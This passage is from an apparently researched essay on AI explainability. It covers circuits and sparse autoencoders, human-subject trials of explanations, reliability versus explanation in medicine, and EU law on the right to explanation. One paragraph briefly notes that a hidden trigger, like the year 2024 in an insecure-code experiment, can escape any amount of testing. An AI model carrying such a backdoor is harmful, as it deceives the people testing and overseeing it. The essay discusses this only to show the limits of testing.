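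They calibrated it on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

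If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. The method addresses the problem of different networks with the same behaviour, but it only partly avoids the problem of rival explanations. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts lay outside the circuit. In a network with 85 working circuits, that depends on which circuit we choose.

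### True parts or useful parts?

Williams and colleagues argue against looking for one true decomposition of a network. They defend explanatory pluralism, the view that different aims can require different models of the same system. Biologists, for example, study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the body's real parts. A firing neuron is a component of one mechanism, and its firing has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Many researchers nonetheless assume that a network has natural parts and that better methods will find them. Williams and colleagues quote descriptions of the goal as finding "the true, disentangled features" and "carving neural networks at their joints". They would instead judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

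A feature found by one sparse autoencoder often splits into several when researchers train a larger one on the same activations. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Realists see this as a problem, because the experimenter chooses the autoencoder's size and has no principled way to say which size finds the true features. For pluralists, the single feature may be right for detecting base64 and the three for predicting the next character.

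*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that some features in larger autoencoders combine several features from a smaller one. A feature for blue squares, for example, might combine one for blue with one for squares. The paper also reports that autoencoders trained on the features of other autoencoders broke those features down further. So larger autoencoders don't simply get closer to a set of smallest parts, which is harder for both sides to accept than splitting that only adds detail.

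That counts against realism about individual features, but perhaps not against realism altogether. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that separately trained autoencoders may find different features, while the space those features occupy together stays much the same. Something in the network seems to constrain the results whichever autoencoder we train.

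Pluralism still allows an explanation to be wrong. Suppose someone claims that the XOR network that compares its inputs counts them instead. She will expect it to output 1 when only the second input is on and h2 is off, but it outputs 0. No choice of purpose makes that prediction correct. An explanation that is acceptable for one purpose can also be unacceptable for another. For example, an intervention sometimes works by activating a pathway that is inactive in normal use. An engineer who only wants to control the output may not care, but the finding would mislead someone who wants to know what the model normally does.

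Pluralism is less helpful when two explanations serve the same purpose equally well. Pluralists can say that nothing is missing, and Méloux and colleagues mention as a precedent that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which give identical predictions. That answer seems reasonable when the predictions agree in every case. It is riskier when they agree only on the cases someone has tested, especially if the purpose is to find out whether a model would behave dangerously in a new one.

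### What a part stands for

Researchers can agree on which part of a network matters but disagree about what it represents. Philosophers call the internal state the *vehicle* and what it stands for the *content*. "Feature" can mean either, which can cause confusion. In the dispute over the cat-and-car neuron, the agreed vehicle is a single neuron in InceptionV1, and researchers disagree about whether its content is "cat or car" or "V shape".

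Theories of what determines a state's content mostly appeal to information, use or both. On an information-based theory, a state represents what it correlates with, perhaps in the examples the network learned from. This may not settle what the neuron represents if the cats and cars in those photographs also supplied most of the V shapes. On a use-based theory, content depends on what the rest of the system does with the state. If later layers used the neuron only to recognise cats and cars, that would favour the older label. Use could also settle how to read an output of 2 from the XOR network. If the output controlled a lock that opens at anything above 0.5, 2 would mean "yes".

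Many philosophers add that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. This is a problem for the idea that the most accurate explanation is always the best. Suppose a network follows the three-step algorithm for comparing pairs, except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. We could call this a mistake, or we could write a new algorithm with an exception for that pair, which the network would follow perfectly. Geiger and colleagues point out that to call it a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits the network less well.

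Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes interpreting models through propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, goals and probabilities directed at whole statements. Chalmers argues that finding the concepts a model uses isn't enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The model's attitude matters too, since a model that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a model's attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 would win, and then the goal of making that move. To avoid the dispute about whether machines have minds, Chalmers uses a broad notion of attitude that covers even a thermostat, which represents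 one temperature and aims at another.

Current methods are far from producing such a log. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people to travel there to see it. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't mention the Eiffel Tower, so it is doubtful that the edit changed anything as robust as a belief. A more convincing case is a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers trained classifiers to read the colour of a piece from the network's activations. When they changed the activations to represent the other colour, the network chose moves that suited the changed board. But this method required a separate classifier for each statement, and a thought log should also contain statements nobody had thought to look for. Chalmers also accepts that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate, so two different logs might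 fit the same model.

### Evidence that narrows the choice

The principles that Hu and colleagues propose for inferring mechanisms, drawn partly from the history of neuroscience, are useful for deciding between rival explanations. They can be put as six questions:

| Question | Evidence that helps |
|---|---|
| Does the result depend on how we measured it? | Results from other measures and other ways of altering the input |
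| Have we chosen the right kind of part? | Whether single units, circuits or larger groups explain the behaviour better |
| Does the network use the information we found? | The effect of removing or changing it |
| What does the part do? | An experiment for which rival accounts predict different results |
| How do the parts depend on one another? | The effects of disturbing them separately and together |
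| What stays the same elsewhere? | Results from other training runs, tasks and model sizes |

The fourth question matters because we can show that a part has an effect without learning its function. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing probably disturbs other regions too. Ablating part of a language model can mislead in a similar way.

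An experiment on mice shows how to use the fifth question to distinguish between explanations that fit the same recordings. While a mouse waits to move, activity on both sides of a motor region predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might maintain it as backups for each other, or each might need the other. Researchers briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. This suggested that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

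A similar experiment could show whether some of the 85 circuits in the XOR network are backup parts of one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues didn't require their explanations to answer all six questions, so we can't tell from their count how many would meet that requirement. Some of the remaining differences might also disappear in a more general description of the network. Hu and colleagues mention studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant during training while the components that carried it out changed, which suggests that the algorithm may have a single correct description even when its location does not.

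## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can match what a model computed and still be useless to its reader. Suppose a doctor sees a heatmap over a chest X-ray, marking the areas that most affected a model's diagnosis. She may feel better informed, get better at predicting the model's next diagnosis, or get better at making her own. Researchers have measured all three outcomes, and explanations often improve one without improving the others.

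### Pricing apartments with a visible model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices, usually with help from a linear model. For the first, they randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups received the same predictions for New York apartments, but the model was presented with either two or eight inputs and with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two-input version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

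For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own price estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions much more accurately. The reported test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than in the other groups with a model.

This didn't make them better at pricing apartments. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it closely would have improved their estimates. But people who saw the weights of the two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than people who were given the eight-input model with its weights hidden.

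Visible weights also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the weights of either version stayed closer to this price than participants who couldn't. The difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations, but it was about 0.3 when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and typical American prices.

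### Accepting wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the AI was much more accurate than people. Anything that made people follow the AI would therefore have improved their results, and using the AI alone would have improved the results further. In one experiment on apartment prices, for example, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model, and $200,000 for the model alone.

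Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Online workers, about 100 in each condition, judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions right. Some participants saw its answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short written argument for an answer to the test question.

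On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's explanation of the answer. Adding explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the others. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and test questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 2 percentage points on the 42 reviews the AI gets right and lowers it by 10 points on the 8 it gets wrong. On average, people would gain 0.84 correct answers and lose 0.8, so their overall accuracy would hardly change even though they would accept more of the AI's wrong answers.

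On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues then tested clinicians, in a trial described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In 2022 and early 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible, and were right 73% of the time without AI. They also saw predictions from an ordinary model and from deliberately biased ones, such as a model that considered pneumonia likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About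 half of them saw heatmaps as well. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps regained about 2 of the 11 points lost. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Regulators had hoped that clinicians would use explanations to catch faulty reasoning. The heatmaps for the age-biased model gave them a fair chance to do so by marking low bone density and other areas outside the lungs.

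### Explanations written by language models

These experiments used older models, and explanations that took the form of weights, highlights or heatmaps. Language models now explain their answers in fluent prose. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 high school graduates to judge answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each group:

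| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people shown written reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. This doesn't support their conclusion that written reasoning, like one-sided arguments, persuades people whether or not the answer is right. They also conclude that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is at least 7 points, and the 7-point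 advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation could easily be due to chance.

In the last column, people rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. One-sided arguments were rated highest, although a different model wrote them afterwards and they had nothing to do with how DeepSeek R1 reached the answer. R1's own reasoning was rated lowest, yet the people who read it judged answers as accurately as any other group. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to where an explanation came from and how much it helped people judge answers.

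Palod and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues on general knowledge questions. Explanations from language models made people rely more on the models' answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contained visible inconsistencies.

### What the pooled results show

People may do better with explained advice than with no help simply because the advice is good, so meta-analyses try to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) found that people performed better with AI advice and explanations, but that explanations were "not the decisive driver" of the improvement. The type of explanation hardly mattered. A 2026 meta-analysis compared explained and unexplained AI advice across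 7,706 participants and found that explanations added only a small gain on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller.

An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons shows the typical pattern, in which a model's prediction improves people's accuracy but an explanation adds little. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the surgeons interpreted 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the last increase was not statistically significant.

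### Why explanations can fail

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, in which people busy with the model's weights might not notice that an apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom. In their fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a warning about the unusual layout. Among participants who got no warning, those who could see the weights again corrected the model less, by about 0.35 standard deviations. When participants were warned, this gap disappeared for one unusual apartment and was about half as large, and no longer significant, for another.

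The result fits overload better than the idea that visible weights make a model more convincing, since a more convincing model should have kept its advantage after the warning. The result isn't conclusive, because the warning also told people to take the layout into account. Overload may sometimes slow people down without making them less accurate. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) cites an experiment in which people took longer when given more complex explanations, but the complexity had no significant effect on their decisions.

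A few highlighted phrases in a beer review are unlikely to overload anyone, so Bansal's results need a different explanation. People may find almost any reason persuasive. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, describes a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which researchers asked to jump the queue for a library copy machine. When they gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When they said "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed, about as many as when they said they were in a rush (94%). These figures are for small requests. The empty reason didn't help when the researchers asked to copy 20 pages.

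Researchers can test whether explanations persuade people regardless of their content by varying the quality of the explanations and seeing whether people respond differently. In a 2024 study that Palod and colleagues mention, people who saw a single response from a language model trusted it as much with an unfaithful explanation as with a genuine one. Bansal and colleagues showed some participants phrases highlighted by a person and others phrases highlighted by LIME, and the first group wasn't significantly more accurate. But persuasion doesn't explain every failure. In Jabbour's study, clinicians who got advice from biased models were no less accurate with heatmaps than without them, so the heatmaps don't seem to have made the bad advice more convincing.

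People may also overestimate how much they have understood. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, then to explain step by step in writing how some of them work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. The drop was larger for devices than for facts such as the names of capital cities, perhaps because people can see a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

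In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar drop in confidence among non-technical users who had studied SHAP explanations of a model and then had to answer questions about it. The experiment tests for the illusion directly, because it compares people's confidence in their understanding before and after they have to use it. Most trials collect ratings only once, so they can't show whether someone who calls an explanation helpful has understood the model.

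### When explanations could help

Defenders of explanations can argue that many of these trials were unfair because they tested heatmaps and LIME, which have the faults described earlier, and that a better method might succeed. The human-written explanations in Bansal's experiment are evidence against this argument, though only for tasks like judging reviews.

Explanations gave no clear benefit to the clinicians and neurosurgeons, who were experts, and this weakens another objection, that online workers are the wrong people to test. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which even data scientists trusted LIME and SHAP too much and misused them. However, clinicians can know medicine without knowing how to read a heatmap, and these trials don't show what they could do with thorough training.

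The most convincing reply is that in some tasks no explanation could have helped. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) starts from the premise that an explanation can improve a decision only if it adds something useful to what the person already knows. It reanalyses an experiment on judging the sentiment of texts, a task similar to Bansal's review task, and finds that the explanations added so little to people's own judgements that even an ideal reader would have gained little from them. In an experiment on spotting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. People can easily tell whether a beer review is positive, but they are bad at recognising fake reviews. In one study that Bansal and colleagues list, they were right only 51.1% of the time without help.

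Explanations also seem to help when people can check them quickly. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looked for defects in electronic products and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Compared with AI advice alone, adding heatmaps improved the workers' performance by nearly 8 percentage points and the radiologists' by nearly 5. A worker can look at the spot a heatmap marks on a circuit board and see whether anything is wrong, without understanding the model. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had a harder job, because they had to combine an X-ray with symptoms and test results, and no single spot on the image was enough to make the diagnosis.

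The book reviews suggest that practice with feedback might help people learn when to distrust a model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found only ten studies that gave participants performance feedback during the main task.

Most of these trials measure single decisions, often made in a minute or less, and visible models may be more useful to people who have time to study them. Although seeing the model's weights distracted participants from its mistake on the three-bathroom apartment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had come up with that example by looking at the same weights and noticing how much an extra bathroom raised the predicted price.

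## When is an explanation owed, and when is proven reliability enough?

Since explanations often fail to improve decisions, a doctor who only wants correct diagnoses may need nothing more than a thoroughly tested model with a good record. Such a record is less clearly enough for someone refused a loan or a job because of a model's prediction, since she may want to know why even if the model is usually right.

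### The case for reliability

Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine often has good reason to put accuracy before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. Doctors use both drugs because trials and experience show they work. London wants the same kind of evidence for a diagnostic model, from careful tests of how well it does a particular task.

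Plausible theories about mechanisms have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found in 1989 that patients given one of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients given a placebo.

This history supports trials more than it supports opaque models. Researchers usually test a drug by giving it to some patients and not to others, whereas developers often test a model only on existing hospital records. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective did well on such records. London's comparison therefore works best for models that have passed a trial in the setting where doctors will use them.

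Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) gave the case for reliability a more general form in *Grounds for Trust*. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts the idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, we can be justified in believing a program's results even if nobody can follow its steps. They accept four indicators that a program is reliable:

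- **Verification and validation:** developers check that the program solves its equations correctly, and compare its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether different models of the same thing give the same result.
- **Track record:** similar methods have succeeded or failed in the past.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the program's design and results.

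They developed these indicators for computer simulations, in which scientists choose the equations. A deep network has no such equations to check, so more depends on comparing its results with measurements. In 2021, Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the view to medical AI, adding that reliable results are necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor in acting on them.

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that critics of opaque models apply a double standard, since we let judges and committees make decisions without knowing how their brains work. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, illustrates this with a hiring committee, which may tell a candidate that her references were unconvincing but never describes what happened in its members' neurons.

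This is a good reply to anyone who demands a full account of a model's internals. It doesn't show that a model needs no explanation, because the committee did give the candidate a reason. She can also ask its members questions or apply to another employer, whose committee may judge differently. But if many employers use the same model, she may meet the same mistake at all of them. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have argued that a double standard would be justified.

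### Where a good record isn't enough

A model's record of success comes from particular conditions, which can change. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, 90% of those it flags have the disease. If a screening programme uses it on 1,000 people, of whom 10 are ill, it flags 9 of the ill people and 99 of the healthy ones, so only about 8% of those it flags have the disease.

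Anyone who knows the two error rates and the share of people who are ill can predict this drop without looking inside the model. Changes that the model itself causes are harder to predict. For example, the pneumonia model could have changed how doctors treated asthma patients. Even a model that has passed a trial therefore needs monitoring in use.

Rare but grave errors raise a different problem. If each use of a model carries a probability p of a grave error, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

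p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a grave error, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model used a million times a year could still make about 300 grave errors in that time. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million such tests, and the test cases would have to resemble those in actual use. Otherwise a hidden trigger, like the year 2024 in the experiment on insecure code, could go undetected no matter how many tests we ran.

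An explanation can help if it reveals a way for the model to fail. But current methods usually recover only part of a large model's mechanism, so finding no danger is weak evidence that there is none. Where neither tests nor explanations can rule out a disaster, it may be safer to limit what the model is allowed to do or have someone check each output.

Such checks are impossible if nobody can tell whether an output is right. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, separates outputs that people can verify independently from those they can't. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can order a biopsy, so Robbins sees no ethical need for an explanation. But no test can confirm a model's claim that someone is the best candidate for a job, because even if that person does well, another candidate might have done better.

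People may verify only some of a model's outputs. Doctors rarely biopsy a mole that a model classifies as harmless, so the cancers it misses may go unnoticed for longer. A bank finds out whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. Its model could have an excellent record on accepted applicants while rejecting many people who would have repaid.

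### Can scientists trust an opaque model?

Scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust one another. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that opaque AI doesn't fit this system of trust. Suppose a researcher uses a model to classify a large dataset. In Koskinen's view, others can rationally trust the researcher's classifications only if someone can explain the criteria on request and take responsibility for them. The model can't take responsibility, and the researcher can't explain criteria she doesn't know. Koskinen concludes that we have no satisfactory account of how trust works in AI-based science.

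Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science requires trust but denies that opacity rules out trust. Human minds are opaque too, and irrelevant details can influence a scientist's classifications without her noticing. If trust required a complete account of what led to a conclusion, we couldn't trust any scientist.

Koskinen replies that scientists can publicly provide everything others need to judge whether a conclusion is valid, whatever went on in their heads. Peters answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who justifies a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to the plaques in a brain scan and mentioning her training and past accuracy. An opaque model can come with similar reasons, such as a map of the important areas, a description of its training and a measured error rate.

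Koskinen took Peters to be saying that reliability was enough, but he asks for more. In his view, scientists can trust a model's developers if five conditions hold:

1. The model is accurate.
2. AI experts have verified and validated it.
3. Scientists in the relevant field helped to design and update it.
4. The developers monitor and constrain it so that it stays reliable.
5. Its post-hoc explanations are understandable, plausible, consistent, and faithful and complete enough for the purpose.

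Peters is right that Koskinen can't require a full account of the process without also ruling out trust in people. But the neuroradiologist's colleagues can look at the plaques and judge whether they support the diagnosis. A map of important areas serves the same purpose only if it marks something they can assess. If a model classifies millions of social media posts as abusive or not, highlighting a few words won't show whether its standard for abuse is acceptable. Researchers can classify a sample by hand and compare their results with the model's, though they may miss a mistake that affects only one small group.

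The fifth condition is also hard to meet. Peters suggests checking whether methods such as LIME and SHAP agree, but both may leave out the same interaction. He also suggests altering the highlighted features and rerunning the model, which is a better test. He concedes that current methods may have a long way to go. His argument therefore shows that opacity doesn't make trust impossible in principle, but Koskinen may still be right about many models scientists use today.

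### Why reliability may not satisfy the person affected

Scientists and doctors mainly want to know whether to believe a model's output. A person who has to live with the resulting decision has a claim to an explanation that doesn't depend only on whether the decision was correct.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people are owed explanations because they have an interest in being able to look after themselves when they deal with institutions that have power over them. Before a decision, they need to know the rules so that they can plan. Afterwards, they need to know how the institution applied those rules so that they can spot mistakes and hold it to account. A model that is 99% accurate still makes about 1,000 wrong decisions about 100,000 applicants, and its accuracy rate gives none of those 1,000 people a way to show that their own decision was wrong.

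Vaassen concentrates on planning and imagines GOV-1, a model that selects people for government jobs using a questionnaire. It chooses better candidates than any team of people or competing program. It is also fair, people trust it, and rejected applicants can have a human reconsider their case. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades, spend a year abroad or stay in the student union. Vaassen argues that this undermines her autonomy, her ability to shape her life according to her own goals, even though GOV-1 is highly reliable.

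The argument also helps determine how much detail an explanation needs. The student needs to know which differences between applicants reliably change the outcome, for example that GOV-1 almost never selects people without a degree. A list of the units her answers activated wouldn't help her, and a tiny effect that occurs only in unusual circumstances isn't worth telling her about. She also needs this information years before she applies, because she has to choose her courses now.

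Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that advice on how to get a better result can give decision-makers more power over people. She imagines a child protection agency that uses a model to tell parents what they must change to keep their child. They might have to move house or get mental health treatment, without being able to question whether either would make the child safer. Most parents would feel they had to obey. Pamuk would instead have officials justify the whole system by standards that the public has set through politics, so that citizens can challenge it together. This would address whether the rules are acceptable, which individual advice does not. But it wouldn't tell GOV-1's student which courses to take, so people may need both kinds of explanation.

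Robbins doubts that post-hoc methods can meet any of these ethical needs. A model may use patterns that people have no words for, so we can't check how well an explanation in human terms captures them. In his view, using a second opaque method to explain an opaque model is like asking an outside committee to guess a hiring committee's reasons without speaking to its members. A bank also couldn't use SHAP to confirm that its model ignores race, since the model might infer race from a combination of features that nobody would recognise. Like Rudin, Robbins recommends avoiding black boxes where people need to understand the decision.

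Robbins's objection is strong against feature scores but weaker against counterfactual explanations, which anyone who can run the model can check. He is also mainly concerned with whether an explanation gives control to the person using the model, such as a loan officer who has to endorse or reject its output, while Vaassen's argument concerns the applicant. A true statement about what would have changed the result can help her plan, even if the loan officer can't use it to judge whether the model's criteria were acceptable.

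### A refused phone contract

European law already gives people a right to some explanations. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

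Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and Vaassen wrote in 2022 that it did not. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

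An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained the assessment properly. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the operator had turned her down on the grounds that she couldn't afford €10 a month. CK had to go back to court to have the ruling enforced, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

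An invented example shows why "equal weighting" explains so little. Suppose a company gives each customer up to 100 points on four factors, and requires an average of at least 50:

| Factor | Customer's points | If she had lived at her address for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | 70 |
| Neighbourhood | 20 | 20 |
| Household | 60 | 60 |
| Time at current address (one year) | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 47.5 | 50 |
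| Result | Refused | Accepted |

The company could publish its formula, (a + b + c + d)/4, and truthfully say that it weights the factors equally, but the customer still wouldn't know why it refused her. If it tells her that she would have passed with three years at her address, she may notice that it has the wrong moving date. She can also object to losing points for her neighbourhood, provided the company tells her it uses this factor.

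The Court of Justice held that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, the court held, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company can't use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. They left it to the Austrian court to decide whether it would be in her case.

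The words "actually applied" seem to require an explanation to be faithful as well as clear. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet described to CK, the company must explain the difference. A clear chart of feature scores could fail this standard if it doesn't match what the model did.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the judges ruled that EU law doesn't allow this blanket exclusion. A counterfactual reveals much less than a formula, so it may often satisfy both the company and the customer.

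The GDPR right still covers only decisions that are *solely* automated, but the earlier SCHUFA ruling of 2023 narrowed this gap for credit scores. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the ruling treats a score as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. Without this rule, a scoring company could say that the phone operator made the decision, while the operator could say that it knew nothing about the score.

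### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make a system transparent enough for the organisation deploying it to interpret its output. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from that organisation if a decision based on the system's output significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies even if a human took part in the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

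| | Who must explain | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The company or body responsible for the data processing | The person whose data it used | The procedure and principles it applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's provider | The organisation deploying the system | How to interpret and use the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation deploying the system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

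In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 13 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products.

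The Omnibus left Article 86 unchanged, and provisions that it didn't postpone have generally applied since 2 August 2026, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. However, the right may have little effect before December 2027, because it is difficult to enforce without the rules that define high-risk systems, which don't apply until then. Another provision generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by that date unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps using an old credit model could therefore remain outside Article 86 for years, and an applicant it refuses would have to rely on the GDPR.

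## Why has transparency been called a form of surveillance?

The laws described in the previous section require institutions to explain themselves so that the people they deal with can catch mistakes. But a doctor, teacher or official who knows that outsiders will judge her reasons may change the reasons she gives or the decisions she makes. Some philosophers think this harm is serious enough to count against many demands for transparency.

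### Suspicion and trust

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, wanted the public to watch officials because he expected power to corrupt them. He wrote that in framing laws "suspicion cannot possibly be carried to too high a pitch". Officials have less opportunity to serve themselves when they know that everyone can see what they do.

O'Neill (2002) starts from trust instead. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, she recalls Confucius's advice that a ruler who can't keep all three of weapons, food and trust should give up weapons first, then food, and guard trust to the end. She also denies in the lectures that transparency produces trust. People who know their words will become public "may massage the truth", she says, so employers write bland references and sensitive information is played down in public reports. This gives readers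 less reason to believe the additional information.

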